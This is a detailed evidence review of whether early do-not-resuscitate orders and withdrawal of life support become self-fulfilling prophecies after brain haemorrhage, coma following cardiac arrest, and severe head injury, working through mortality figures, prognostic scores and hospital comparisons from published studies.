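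A later study of Californian hospitals, *Early Do-Not-Resuscitate Orders and Outcome After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, covered 9,958 patients from 2013 and 2014. Doctors wrote early orders for 20.1% of patients, of whom 54.2% died in hospital, compared with 16.0% of the rest. A 10% increase in a hospital's use of orders went with a 26% higher likelihood of death, a stronger association than before. However, the relative risk of having an order was similar in hospitals that used many orders and hospitals that used few. The study therefore suggests that the orders may no longer be a marker of less aggressive care, which was Hemphill's explanation for the association.

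### Five days of full treatment

Between December 2009 and August 2013, Morgenstern and colleagues enrolled 109 patients at five US hospitals that offered full treatment for at least the first five days. All had a coma score of 12 or less, and nobody planned a do-not-resuscitate order or withdrawal of support for them during those five days. Seven received a do-not-resuscitate order before day five anyway.

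The researchers used the ICH Score to calculate how many of these patients should have died. Thirteen had a score of one, 43 had two, 39 had three, 13 had four and one had five, so the expected number of deaths was:

13 × 0.13 + 43 × 0.26 + 39 × 0.72 + 13 × 0.97 + 1 × 1.00 ≈ 55

Predicted mortality for the group was 50%, but 22 people (20.2%) died within 30 days. The difference was 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.5 to 37.7). Mortality was lower than predicted at each level of the score.

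Survival could have come at the price of severe disability, so the researchers also followed the patients' recovery. After 90 days, they had data on 107 people:

| State after 90 days | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Able at least to walk without another person's help | 29.9% |
| Moderately severe disability | 21.5% |
| Bedridden and needing help with all daily activities | 21.5% |
| Dead | 27.1% |

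The first row includes about nine people whose ICH Score put their chance of dying within a month at 72% or 97%. Many patients also improved late. Between day 30 and day 90, the number who could walk without help rose from 16 to 32, and the number who were bedridden fell from 41 to 23. A doctor who judged the outcome at one month would have thought it much worse than it turned out to be. The study had no comparison group for disability, though, so it can't show whether full treatment increased the share of patients who survived bedridden.

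One objection is that the enrolled patients were not typical. Of 417 candidates with low enough coma scores and no earlier do-not-resuscitate order, 148 received one before day five and did not enter the study. Another 160 did not enter for other reasons, such as having no family available to consent. The 148 were older than the enrolled patients (median or average age 73 against 62) and more deeply comatose (median coma score 5 against 7).

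Morgenstern and colleagues reply that they compared each patient with the prediction for that patient's own score, so the group's milder condition already lowers the expected number of deaths. This is only a partial answer because the score is coarse. A coma score of 5 earns the same single point as a coma score of 12, and a 31 cm³ bleed earns the same as one of 120 cm³. Doctors can also see things that the score leaves out. *Severity assessment in maximally treated ICH patients* (Sembill, Gerner and colleagues, 2017) studied 583 patients at a university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. The strongest predictor of an early decision to limit care was the loss of brainstem reflexes, which the ICH Score does not count. It was present in 67% of patients with such a decision and 8.5% of the others.

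A rough calculation shows how much selection would be needed to explain Morgenstern's result. There were about 33 fewer deaths than the score predicted. If the score were right on average for everyone under full treatment, the 148 patients who were left out would have had about 33 more deaths than predicted with full treatment, or a mortality about 22 percentage points above their own scores' prediction. In the 2010 study, mortality among patients with early orders was about 19 points higher than the ICH Score predicted, but that figure includes any deaths caused by limiting their care. Selection alone would therefore have to raise mortality slightly more than selection and limited treatment together did in the earlier data. That is possible, since the two groups of patients were different, but it seems unlikely.

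The patients might have done better than the score predicted for other reasons. Intensive care had improved in the decade since the score was developed, and the five hospitals were enthusiastic about treating haemorrhage. Some patients had already survived a transfer, although the gap was no smaller among those who came directly. The 30 points are therefore better read as the combined result of full treatment, modern care and some selection than as the effect of avoiding a do-not-resuscitate order. Morgenstern and colleagues acknowledge that it may be a "best case scenario". They also enrolled only one patient with a score of five, so they could not tell whether such patients would benefit.

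### A score that tracks doctors' decisions

If doctors limit treatment for the same reasons that give a patient a high score, the score may look accurate partly because it predicts what the doctors will do. Sembill and colleagues found in the Erlangen data that the ICH Score predicted decisions to limit care in the first 24 hours (AUC 0.88) better than it predicted short-term death (AUC 0.80).

Doctors had limited care this early for 112 patients, and all of them died, after a median stay of one day. When the researchers looked only at the other 471, whom they call maximally treated, the AUC for death fell from 0.80 to 0.67. Some of this drop would have happened even if the limits had made no difference, because the 112 excluded patients had a median score of four and their deaths were the easiest for the score to rank correctly. The error at the top of the scale is harder to dismiss, since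 the model predicted that 97% of the 45 maximally treated patients with a score of four or more would die, and 42% did.

Doctors could have reached the same view from the scan and the patient's condition, so none of this shows that they were acting on the score itself. Zahuranec, Fagerlin and colleagues (2016), in *Variability in physician prognosis and recommendations after intracerebral hemorrhage*, tested this by surveying neurologists and neurosurgeons. The survey presented two written cases and randomly varied details such as the patient's age and coma score. Doctors who saw a favourable prognostic score were less likely to recommend limits on treatment. The score can therefore act as an influential predictor, at least in hypothetical cases.

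In recent records, withdrawal still rises steeply with the score. *Association of the ICH Score With Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment* covers 12,426 patients, with data up to 2022. Compared with patients who scored zero to two, the odds of withdrawal were about nine times as high for those who scored three or four, and nearly 19 times as high for those who scored five or six. Of the patients who scored five or six, 34% survived, whereas in the 2001 figures every patient who scored five died. Region, insurance status and race also helped to predict withdrawal, which is hard to explain if the decisions depended only on how badly hurt the patients were.

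### Would the patients have recovered?

To estimate how many of the 112 Erlangen patients could have survived, Sembill and colleagues paired 69 of them with similar patients who were fully treated. Of the fully treated patients, 35 survived and 13 recovered well enough to walk without help. Nine of the patients with early limits had refused further treatment in an advance directive, so the researchers calculated that the hospital might have denied a chance of survival to 26 of 69, or 38%.

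The researchers found no match for the other 43, who may well have been the most severely injured. If none of those 43 could have lived, the matched results would imply about 35 possible survivors and 13 good recoveries among all 112 patients. Even this estimate assumes that the matching captured everything doctors saw at the bedside.

In *Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Therapy in Patients With Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2016), Weimer, Nowacki and Frontera reached a more reassuring conclusion. They studied 383 patients in a specialist intensive care unit, of whom 121 had bleeding within the brain tissue and the rest had bleeding around the brain. Twenty-six died after doctors withdrew treatment. The researchers used models built from patients who had received maximal treatment to estimate what would have happened to the 26 if treatment had continued.

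The median predicted risk of dying in hospital was 35%, but the median predicted risk of being dead or severely disabled after 12 months was 98%. As a check, the researchers applied their models to 20 similar patients who had stayed on full treatment. The models predicted at least an 80% risk of death or severe disability for 16 of them, and the observed outcomes matched. The researchers concluded that withdrawal "may not represent a self-fulfilling prophecy".

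That holds only for the combined outcome of death or severe disability. Most of the 26 patients would probably have left hospital alive, so withdrawing treatment did change whether they died there. It made little difference to the combined outcome because the alternative to death was nearly always severe disability. Someone who would never want to live with severe disability can find the 98% reassuring, but the 35% matters more to someone who would accept it.

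The Erlangen and Weimer results are also less contradictory than they seem. Weimer's team withdrew treatment from about 7% of its patients, using an explicit procedure. In Erlangen, doctors limited care for 19% within a day, and 94 of those 112 patients received no further treatment after the diagnosis. We expect more mistakes when doctors decide sooner and about more people.

*Early care limitation after ICH in a population-based study* (Lambea-Gil, Camps-Renom and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,821 patients in Catalonia. Doctors limited care for 355 of them in the first 24 hours and for another 102 by 72 hours. Three months later, 39 of the 355 had a good outcome, compared with none of the 102. The researchers suggest that later decisions match patients' real prognosis better, which supports waiting before limiting care.

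This inference has the same problem as the coma test with no recorded errors. Ninety-four of the 102 patients died after doctors had limited their care, so the lack of good outcomes can't show that the decisions were right. Waiting may well improve a forecast, since doctors can see whether the patient is getting worse, but these outcomes are poor evidence that it does.

The patients whose early limits were reversed are more informative. Doctors returned 105 of the 355 to active treatment by 72 hours, and 26.7% of these had a good outcome, compared with 6.5% of patients who were alive after a day but whose limits stayed in place. Treatment doesn't explain the whole difference, because doctors may have reversed the limits when a patient was improving, and patients had to live long enough to have them reversed. However, the two groups had broadly similar injuries on arrival, and reversals were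 more common among patients who moved to a major stroke centre. Some of those patients may have had their limits reversed because they had new doctors, rather than because their condition had changed.

### Waiting longer and treating more

American guidelines first addressed the problem in 2007, when they advised against starting do-not-resuscitate orders in the first 24 hours (Patient Care Online, *New Guidelines Issued for Intracerebral Hemorrhage*). The 2015 edition encouraged aggressive early care and recommended postponing new orders until the second full day in hospital. *Predictors of do-not-attempt-resuscitation decisions* (Soomägi, Viktorisson and Sunnerhagen, 2023) still gave this as the current American advice. By 2026, according to Lambea-Gil and colleagues, the major American and European guidelines recommended waiting at least 48 to 72 hours before assessing prognosis. This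 goes further than delaying the order, because a doctor who has already decided that a patient will die may treat her differently even without a written order.

Hemphill made a similar objection in 2007, writing that a ban on orders in the first 24 hours "is not the answer". He thought the hospital's general attitude caused the harm. Early decisions have remained common. In Gothenburg, where the Swedish guidelines gave no specific advice on the matter, Soomägi and colleagues found orders for 164 of 307 patients with large or deep-seated bleeds, three quarters of them in the first 24 hours. The Catalan hospitals followed American and European guidelines, but their doctors still limited care for a fifth of patients on the first day. Only about 1% of the Catalan patients had advance directives on record, so written refusals can explain few of these decisions.

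Sembill and colleagues tried to fix the forecast instead. They built the max-ICH score from the 471 Erlangen patients without early limits, to predict disability or death after a year. It gives up to ten points for the severity of the stroke symptoms, age, use of anticoagulants, blood in the ventricles and the size of the bleed, which is scored differently depending on its location. Its AUC in these patients was 0.81, against 0.72 for the ICH Score. It also predicted certain death for only four of the 583 patients, compared with 21 for the ICH Score.

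Leaving out patients with early limits on care removes many deaths that followed from doctors' decisions, but the remaining patients still aren't a fair sample. The developers had few fully treated patients who resembled the 112 they left out, so the new score is least certain for the patients whose prognosis doctors most need to know. They counted 44 patients as maximally treated even though doctors had limited their care after the first day. They also compared the scores on the same patients they had used to build the new one, which tends to favour it.

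At Salford Royal Hospital in England, staff changed the treatment rather than the forecast. Between 2015 and 2016 they introduced a "care bundle" for brain haemorrhage with three parts: rapid reversal of anticoagulants, intensive lowering of blood pressure, and a clear route for referral to neurosurgeons. None of these concerned resuscitation orders, but the orders became less common anyway. Minhas, Sammut-Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Are do-not-resuscitate orders associated with limitations of care beyond their intended purpose*, give the figures:

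| | Before (353 patients) | During (265) | After (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order within 24 hours | 27.5% | 17.7% | 16.1% |
| Critical care within 72 hours | 18.4% | 28.7% | 29.8% |
| Died within 30 days | 28.0% | 21.5% | 15.7% |

Mortality fell by 44% in relative terms. An earlier analysis of the same project estimated that fewer early orders accounted for about 53% of the bundle's effect on survival, and more admissions to critical care for about 11%. These estimates treat the orders as a step between the bundle and survival. They would be too high if something else, such as a more hopeful attitude among staff, both discouraged orders and saved lives in other ways.

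Resuscitation itself can explain almost none of the improvement. If patients in the last period had died at the earlier rate, about 30 more would have died. But Minhas and colleagues found only one patient during or after the change whom staff resuscitated after heart or breathing had stopped, and that patient had pulled out a breathing tube. Early orders were associated with much larger differences in other care. After adjustment for age and severity, patients with an early order had 93% lower odds of admission to critical care and nearly nine times the odds of starting palliative care within 72 hours. They did not wait measurably longer for blood pressure treatment or anticoagulant reversal.

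This fits Hemphill's view that an early order is mostly a sign of how much treatment the hospital intends to give. The evidence is still a before-and-after comparison at one hospital. The share of patients with no disability before their stroke rose from 62% to 76%, and patients in the later periods took longer to reach the hospital, so some of those most likely to die quickly may never have arrived. Minhas and colleagues make no causal claim, and because they followed patients for only 30 days, they could not say how disabled the additional survivors were.

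## Coma after cardiac arrest

Patients like Hans, who are comatose after a cardiac arrest, seldom die in hospital from the brain damage alone. Neurologists at the university hospital in Mannheim, Germany, assessed 215 such patients between 2016 and 2021 and judged the prognosis poor for 116. All 116 died in hospital, 113 of them after doctors withdrew treatment (Daun, Ebert and colleagues, 2023, *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*).

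The Mannheim records can't show how many of the 113 might have recovered. Hospitals in South Korea and parts of Italy, which rarely withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, offer better evidence. A group of German hospitals has also followed a smaller number of patients whose treatment continued.

### Six warning signs and a rule of two

The current European rule is in the *European Resuscitation Council and European Society of Intensive Care Medicine guidelines 2025*. According to *The neurological phoenix*, a clinical framework that summarises it, doctors look for six signs of a poor outcome:

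| Test | Unfavourable finding |
|---|---|
| Reflexes of the eye | At 72 hours, the pupils don't shrink in bright light and the eyelids don't close when something touches the eye |
| EEG (electrical activity recorded from the scalp) | After 24 hours, the recording is almost flat, or has bursts of activity between almost flat stretches |
| Evoked potentials (the brain's response to a small electric pulse at the wrist) | From 24 hours, the expected response, called the N20, is missing on both sides |
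| Blood level of neuron-specific enolase, a protein that damaged nerve cells release | Above 60 µg per litre at 48 or 72 hours, or rising |
| CT or MRI scan | Widespread damage from lack of oxygen |
| Observation of the muscles | Within 72 hours, the whole body jerks continuously for at least half an hour |

Doctors apply the rule to patients who still can't follow simple commands at least 72 hours after their heart restarted. They first rule out other explanations, such as sedatives, a low body temperature, very low blood pressure or an infection. A poor outcome is then likely if the patient has two or more of the six signs. If the patient has one sign or none, and no clear evidence of recovery, the prognosis is indeterminate, meaning the tests don't meet the agreed standard for predicting a poor outcome. The guidelines advise doctors to keep observing such patients and test them again.

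The 2021 version of the rule covered only patients whose response to pain was, at best, an abnormal bending of the arms. The 2025 version also covers patients who are less deeply unconscious, and it adds signs of a likely good outcome. *Early Prediction of Neurological Outcome After Cardiac Arrest* describes the added signs as an attempt to leave fewer patients in the indeterminate group.

American guidelines are looser. The American Heart Association's *Part 11* (2025) added signs of a good outcome and a second blood marker of nerve damage, and it says doctors may consider the blood markers in combination with other tests. Its chart of favourable and unfavourable signs counts missing eye reflexes and the burst pattern on the EEG only from 72 hours onwards. In a commentary, *Post-Cardiac Arrest*, PulmCCM complains that American doctors got a list of signs while European doctors got an algorithm.

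Requiring two signs helps because a test can be wrong. Suppose two tests each wrongly predict a poor outcome for 5% of the patients who would recover. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of those patients. But errors may have a common cause. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* lists sedation as a possible source of error for both the EEG and the eye reflexes, so too much sedative could make a patient fail both tests. A flat EEG with a missing N20 is more convincing than a flat EEG with missing eye reflexes, because sedation is not among the main sources of error for the N20.

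The same paper reports that most studies found a false positive rate of 0% for each of several signs on its own. But deaths after treatment is withdrawn can hide false positives, and some appear when doctors keep treating. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues, 2021) covers 127 patients in Berlin who had been off continuous sedation for at least a day. Eighteen had an almost flat EEG between five and fourteen days after their arrest. One of them, a 67-year-old woman whose doctors had stopped her sedatives four and a half days before the recording, had regained consciousness by the time she left intensive care. Another patient recovered well despite an enolase level above 90 µg per litre, a stricter threshold than the European one.

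### Decisions in the first three days

Doctors often decide to withdraw life-sustaining treatment before the 72 hours are up. *Association of early withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Elmer, Torres and colleagues, 2016) studied patients whose doctors had withdrawn it early because they expected severe brain damage. According to *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025), that study and another from 2019 both found that fewer of these patients survived with a good outcome than matched patients whose treatment had continued. Matching patients this early is difficult because doctors haven't yet done many of the tests that would show whether two patients are alike.

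More recent records from Pittsburgh show how early some decisions come. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, give the timing for 867 patients who died there between 2010 and 2022 after doctors withdrew life support because of the expected brain damage. For comparison, they give the time to waking for 620 patients who left hospital conscious:

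| | First quarter | Half | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors had withdrawn life support by | 37 hours | 76 hours | 127 hours |
| Patients with a good outcome had woken by | 34 hours | 47 hours | 91 hours |

A quarter of the withdrawals took place within 37 hours, when more than half of the patients who would later leave hospital conscious had not yet woken. At 72 hours, more than a quarter of those patients still hadn't woken. The second row may also make waking look faster than it naturally is, because patients whose doctors withdrew life support on the second day could not wake on the fifth.

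These figures don't show that the patients who died early would have woken. Elmer and his colleagues later asked specialists to review the Pittsburgh deaths, and the specialists were more pessimistic about patients who had died within 72 hours than about those who had died later. Some early decisions were probably about patients with obviously devastating injuries.

### Thirty-eight experts review 1,431 deaths

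For that review, Elmer and colleagues started from 2,391 patients who arrived comatose. They knew the outcome with treatment for 960 of them: 620 left hospital conscious, 94 left hospital unresponsive and 246 became brain dead. The chances of the other 1,431 were uncertain, because 867 died after doctors withdrew life support and 564 died of organ failure or a further cardiac arrest. The researchers counted the 564 as uncertain because doctors might have held back treatments such as dialysis from patients they expected to do badly.

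They recruited 38 international experts. In video meetings, groups of three or four experts saw each patient's history, scans and EEG recordings and could ask questions. Each expert then separately estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued, on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The experts spent 1,032 hours on this in total.

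In 518 cases (36.2%), every expert put the chance below 1%. In 227 cases (15.9%), every expert put it at 1% or more. In the remaining 686 (47.9%), they disagreed about which side of 1% the patient belonged on. The researchers also tried higher thresholds:

| Chance of waking and leaving hospital | Every expert put it this high | At least one expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 227 (15.9%) | 913 (63.8%) |
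| 5% or more | 70 (4.9%) | 443 (31.0%) |
| 10% or more | 18 (1.3%) | 203 (14.2%) |

The paper's headline figure is that at least one expert saw some potential for recovery in 63.8% of the patients. A patient counts towards this figure even if only one of three or four experts put the chance of recovery at 1%, so it is not the share who would have recovered. The figure would also grow if more experts looked at each case.

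We can get a rough minimum for the number of recoveries by taking every estimate at the bottom of its range. Using the most pessimistic expert in each case, the expected number is:

157 × 0.01 + 52 × 0.05 + 18 × 0.10 ≈ 6

Using the most optimistic expert, it is:

470 × 0.01 + 240 × 0.05 + 203 × 0.10 ≈ 37

Both sums are too low, because many estimates would have been above the bottom of the range. Even so, they suggest that the experts' opinions are compatible with from a handful to several dozen or more lost recoveries among the 1,431.

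These opinions are hard to evaluate because several things could have made the experts too pessimistic. They knew that the patients had died, which may have made death seem more inevitable than it was. They had also learned to make prognoses without feedback on forecasts that were too gloomy. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave somewhat lower estimates than outsiders did.

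The researchers tried to check the experts' judgement by including 30 patients who had recovered, with the outcome concealed. The experts' median estimate was above 50%, and nobody put any of these patients below 25%. But this was an easier task, because the experts saw information from the whole hospital stay, which might well have included signs of improvement. The test shows that they could recognise a patient who was recovering, but not whether they could tell a patient with a 10% chance from one with no chance, which is what the other 1,431 cases required.

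If researchers instead assume nothing about those patients, the share of good outcomes under full treatment could be anywhere from 26% to 86%. Elmer and his colleagues consider this range too wide to be useful. Narrowing it without relying on opinion requires observing patients whose treatment continued.

### Patients whose treatment continued

Lagebrant and colleagues did this by combining four studies. Two were international trials of temperature control after cardiac arrest, in which doctors could withdraw life support after a formal assessment about four days in. The other two were registries of patients in Korean and Italian hospitals where doctors rarely or never withdrew life support. The researchers selected 497 trial patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because of the expected brain damage. Half of these withdrawals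 came within 143 hours, or about six days.

The researchers calculated each patient's likelihood of withdrawal from details such as age, sex, heart rhythm and the time until the heart restarted. They then paired trial patients with Korean or Italian controls who had a similar likelihood and exactly the same number of unfavourable findings under the 2021 European rule. Six months later, the outcomes were:

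| | Support withdrawn | Korean controls | Support withdrawn | Italian controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more findings: good outcome | 0/133 | 0/133 | 0/69 | 0/69 |
| Two or more findings: alive, severely disabled | 0/133 | 20/133 (15%) | 0/69 | 17/69 (25%) |
| All matched patients: good outcome | 1/298 (0.3%) | 55/298 (18%) | 0/166 | 43/166 (26%) |
| All matched patients: alive, poor outcome | 4/297 (1%) | 41/298 (14%) | 2/165 (1%) | 37/166 (22%) |

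A good outcome here means that the patient could manage the basic activities of daily life without help.

The first row is the best evidence we have that the European rule works. Including unmatched controls, 413 Korean and Italian patients had two or more unfavourable findings, and none of them recovered well. The 95% confidence interval for the true recovery rate extends up to about 0.9%. Because these patients stayed on life support, withdrawal can't explain the result. Elmer and his colleagues point out that doctors in such places may still treat a patient less intensively once they expect a poor outcome, so the forecast may still have influenced the controls' outcomes.

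The third row needs more care. In their abstract, Lagebrant and her colleagues attach the 18% and 26% to patients with an indeterminate prognosis. But the denominators, 298 and 166, cover all the matched patients, including many with two or more findings. Among the controls, 150 Koreans and 72 Italians had two or more. If none of them recovered well, as the first row suggests, all the good outcomes came from the others:

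Korean controls: 55 / (298 − 150) = 55/148 ≈ 37%

Italian controls: 43 / (166 − 72) = 43/94 ≈ 46%

The recovery rate for patients with fewer than two unfavourable signs was therefore about twice as high as the abstract implies. Some of these patients (41 Koreans and 15 Italians) had undergone fewer than two of the tests, so doctors might have found a second unfavourable sign with more testing.

This probably does not mean that withdrawal deprived about four in ten of the indeterminate patients of a good recovery. The trial patients were still unconscious when their doctors withdrew life support, in half the cases after almost six days or longer, but the researchers did not match on whether the control was still unconscious at that point. A Korean man with one unfavourable finding who woke on day four could be the control for a trial patient who was still in a coma on day six, even though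 their chances on day six would have been very different.

The results for whole cohorts are another reason for caution. When the researchers matched all eligible patients, including those who had woken and those who had died for other reasons, 31–32% had a good outcome in both the trials and the control group. If withdrawal had prevented many good recoveries, we might expect a lower percentage in the trials.

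Using the Korean results, Lagebrant and her colleagues estimate that 88 of 496 patients (18%) would have recovered well if their doctors had not withdrawn life support. The trials had 2,768 eligible patients, so 88 lost recoveries would lower the overall rate of good recovery by only about three percentage points. With at most 1,339 Korean patients available to match, the margin of error on the difference between the Korean and trial rates is at least 3.5 points either way. The similar overall rates therefore make a very large loss unlikely, but they can't rule out 88 lost recoveries. Better care in the trial hospitals could also have hidden the loss by saving other patients.

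Waiting longer did not by itself make the decisions safer. Among patients whose doctors withdrew life support before the 143-hour midpoint, 71% had two or more unfavourable findings, and 10–15% of their controls recovered well. Among those whose doctors withdrew it later, 54% had two or more such findings, and 23–30% of their controls recovered well. The later group contained more of the unclear cases. The missing information about coma matters most for this group, because a patient still unconscious after a week has less in common with a control who woke on day four.

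Of the 497 patients, 303 had two or more findings. The doctors of the others didn't break the 2021 rule, since the trials had enrolled their patients before it came out. In Mannheim, where a stricter German standard called for three agreeing signs, doctors still withdrew treatment from 19 of the 52 patients with an indeterminate prognosis. Daun and colleagues advise caution about limiting treatment so early.

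### Errors that disappear in the second week

In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) avoid the uncertainty about who was still in a coma. They enrolled patients at eight German hospitals between 2014 and 2017 who remained comatose three days after their arrest, when sedation had ended. They analysed the 101 whose doctors did not withdraw life support in the first 28 days and whose condition after a year was known. After a year, 33 had a good outcome and 43 had died.

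Since doctors kept treating these patients, the errors of each test are visible. The table shows how many patients with a good outcome had an unfavourable result, based on the last test within each period:

| Test | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Eye reflexes | 5/29 (17%) | 1/33 (3%) |
| EEG | 2/19 (11%) | 0/20 |
| N20 response | 0/16 | 0/20 |
| Enolase of 90 µg per litre or more | 0/32 | 0/33 |

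The low false positive rates depended largely on repeating the tests. When the researchers used each patient's first result within the 14 days instead of the last, the false positive rate rose from 3% to 18% for the reflexes and from 0% to 10% for the EEG. A doctor who relied on a single bad result in the first week would sometimes have given up on a patient whose brain was recovering.

In the first week, 15 patients had two or more unfavourable signs, and one of them recovered well. That patient had failed the reflex and EEG tests. Sedation can affect both tests, but the study had tried to exclude sedated patients, and the researchers don't say what caused the failures. The patient's N20 response was present, enolase was below the threshold, and no unfavourable sign remained by the second week. By day 14, 16 patients had two or more unfavourable signs, and none recovered well. With so few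 patients, the true rate of good recovery could still be as high as about 21%.

Goetze and her colleagues say their result agrees with the Korean and Italian studies, in which every recommended pair of findings was free of errors. This is reassuring, but it should not be counted as a third confirmation on top of Lagebrant's, because Lagebrant's controls came from the same two registries. The evidence for the rule of two comes mainly from those 413 patients, and a small German group gave consistent results.

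The German study provides better evidence about patients without two unfavourable signs. In the first week, 71 of the 86 patients with enough test results had one sign or none, and 29 of these (41%) recovered well. This is close to the 37% and 46% among the Korean and Italian controls, but every patient in the German study had still been comatose after three days. The figure may not apply to a patient who is still in a coma on day six, since some of the 29 had probably woken by then. But it shows that patients with indeterminate results on the usual tests still have a substantial chance of a good recovery.

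The researchers also used the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, on which staff score a patient from 0 to 23 by how he responds to sounds, touch and other stimuli. A patient's first score did little to predict his eventual outcome, but his best score in the first two weeks was a better predictor. Nineteen of the 71 patients never scored above 3, and 17 of them had a poor outcome. The other two recovered well, so a low score alone would be a weak basis for withdrawing life support.

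#### Who was missing from the German study

Before the final analysis, Goetze and her colleagues excluded 39 patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support within 28 days. These patients had much worse test results than those who stayed in the study. Of those excluded, 48% had no N20 response, compared with 7% of the patients who had a poor outcome under continued treatment. Their median enolase level was 81.6 µg per litre, against 29.6.

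The researchers take this as a sign that the doctors had not been giving up on recoverable patients. They also fitted a statistical model to the 101 included patients and applied it to 30 of the excluded ones. It predicted at least a 90% chance of a poor outcome for 27 of them. One of the other three, a 36-year-old with a predicted chance of 20%, died after 90 days. The researchers suspect that doctors withdrew treatment from these three because of serious illness in other organs, but they did not examine the individual decisions.

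The comparison makes it less likely that doctors withdrew treatment from many people who would have recovered. However, most of the patients with a missing N20 had left the sample, so only three of the 61 patients tested by day 14 had this sign. The study therefore provides very little evidence about how reliable the sign is, even though it was common among the patients whose treatment ended early.

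Doctors and families of the patients who stayed in the study saw the test results, so an unfavourable result could still have contributed to a later death. The researchers did not record why patients died or whether anyone limited treatment after the first 28 days. They also left out brain scans, so they couldn't test the full European rule. Doerrfuss and colleagues offer some reassurance about the later deaths. Their hospital in Berlin had kept treating a number of patients despite poor findings, followed them over the long term and saw no unexpected late recovery.

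### Surviving with a severe disability

Doctors who withdraw life support are often trying to spare a patient a life he would not have wanted. Continued treatment does produce more survivors with severe neurological disability. In the Korean and Italian hospitals, 15% and 25% of the matched patients with two or more unfavourable findings were alive after six months, all with this level of disability. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that about 69 of the 303 trial patients with two or more findings would have survived with severe disability if their doctors had continued treatment.

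Withdrawing life support changed whether some of those 303 patients lived and when the others died. It probably prevented a good recovery in none or almost none of them. If a patient would have refused to live with a severe disability, the family has a strong reason to accept withdrawal once two findings agree.

The choice is harder when the prognosis is indeterminate. Take the matched Korean controls as a whole. Out of every 100, about 18 recovered well, 14 survived with a poor outcome and 68 died. Among the Italian controls, the figures were 26, 22 and 52. A simple calculation shows how strongly someone would have to object to disability before withdrawal became the better option. Give death a value of 0, a good recovery a value of 1 and survival with a severe disability a value of −d, so that d measures how much worse than death the patient considers it. Continuing treatment is then better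 on average if:

chance of good recovery > d × chance of severe disability

With the Korean figures, this holds as long as d is below 18.5/13.8, or about 1.3. With the Italian figures, the limit is about 1.2. For this not to hold, a patient would have to think severe disability is worse than death by more than a good recovery is better than death. Some people do, but a doctor shouldn't assume it. The limit would be higher for patients without two unfavourable findings, because this group included all of the good recoveries but only some of the disabled survivors.

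No patient in the data with two or more findings recovered well, so the inequality holds only if d is negative. Continuing treatment then makes sense for hardly anyone except a patient who would rather live with a severe disability than die.

The numbers in this calculation are uncertain. The estimated chance of a good recovery could be too high for a patient who has been in a coma for six days, because some controls may have woken early. The estimates of disability are unstable too. Using the Korean controls, Lagebrant and her colleagues calculate that 61 of all 496 patients would have survived with a poor outcome, fewer than the 69 they calculate for just the 303 of them with two or more findings. The calculation also leaves out the discomfort of intensive care and the strain on the family.

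"Poor outcome" also covers very different conditions. Of the 25 survivors with a poor outcome after a year in Goetze and colleagues' study, nine had a moderately severe disability and 16 a severe one. At least a quarter of those they retested had the highest score on the coma scale, so some people in this category were fully conscious but needed a lot of physical help. Elmer and colleagues counted leaving hospital conscious but dependent on others as a good outcome, because most patients in that state continue to improve over the following months. A family that hears only "a poor outcome is likely" can't tell which of these conditions the doctor means.

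We also can't assume that most withdrawals simply carried out the patient's earlier instructions. In Pittsburgh, Elmer and colleagues excluded 325 patients whose treatment ended solely because of wishes they had already expressed. In the 867 withdrawals they kept, doctors and families relied on a forecast of the damage to the brain. The relatives may well have considered what the patient would have wanted, but their answer would depend on whether the doctor put the chance of a good recovery at 1% or 40%.

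For indeterminate cases, *Timing of neuroprognostication in the ICU* (2025) suggests a time-limited trial, in which doctors and relatives agree to continue treatment for a set period and then decide again. The German results are a reason to extend such a trial into the second week, when most false alarms had cleared and the coma scale had become informative. Waiting also carries a risk for a patient who would rather die than live without awareness, because if he starts to breathe without the ventilator before he wakes, his family can no longer let him die by switching it off.

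## Head injury and extremely preterm birth compared across hospitals

Hospitals in the same country can also differ in how readily they withhold or stop life-sustaining treatment. Comparing them is like comparing Korean and Italian patients after cardiac arrest, but with fewer differences in law, training and equipment. Researchers have compared hospitals for people with severe head injuries, where doctors decide whether to stop treatment, and for babies born about four months early, where doctors decide whether to start it.

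### Six Canadian trauma centres

A head injury counts as severe if the patient scores 8 or less on the Glasgow Coma Scale. *Factors associated with withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy in severe traumatic brain injury* (Côte, Turgeon and colleagues, 2011) covers 720 such patients, all on ventilators. The researchers picked them at random from the records of six Canadian hospitals, 120 from each. The patients entered intensive care in 2005 or 2006, and their average age was 42.

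Of the 720 patients, 228 (31.7%) died in hospital, and 160 of those deaths (70%) followed withdrawal of life support. Mortality ranged from 10.8% at one hospital to 44.2% at another, and the share of deaths that followed withdrawal ranged from 45% to 87%. Patients' age, sex, coma score and pupil reaction to light did not account for these differences between hospitals. On one common statistical measure, those four characteristics explained about 9% of the variation in withdrawal, and adding the hospital raised the figure to about 22%.

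Many of the decisions came early, with 46% of the deaths after withdrawal occurring within three days of the patient reaching intensive care. The recorded reasons included the medical team's view that the patient was unlikely to survive, in 54% of cases, and an expected poor recovery of the brain, in 29%. In 34%, relatives had said that the patient would not have wanted the likely outcome. Some cases had more than one recorded reason.

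Since every hospital contributed 120 patients, we can compare the two extremes directly:

| | Smallest share of deaths after withdrawal | Largest share of deaths after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Died after withdrawal | 18 | 46 |
| Died without withdrawal | 22 | 7 |
| Survived | 80 | 67 |

The second hospital had 28 more deaths after withdrawal than the first, but only 13 more deaths overall. If the two hospitals' patients had been equally ill and equally well treated, about 13 of the additional 28 people would have survived without withdrawal, and the other 15 would have died anyway, at a different time and in a different way.

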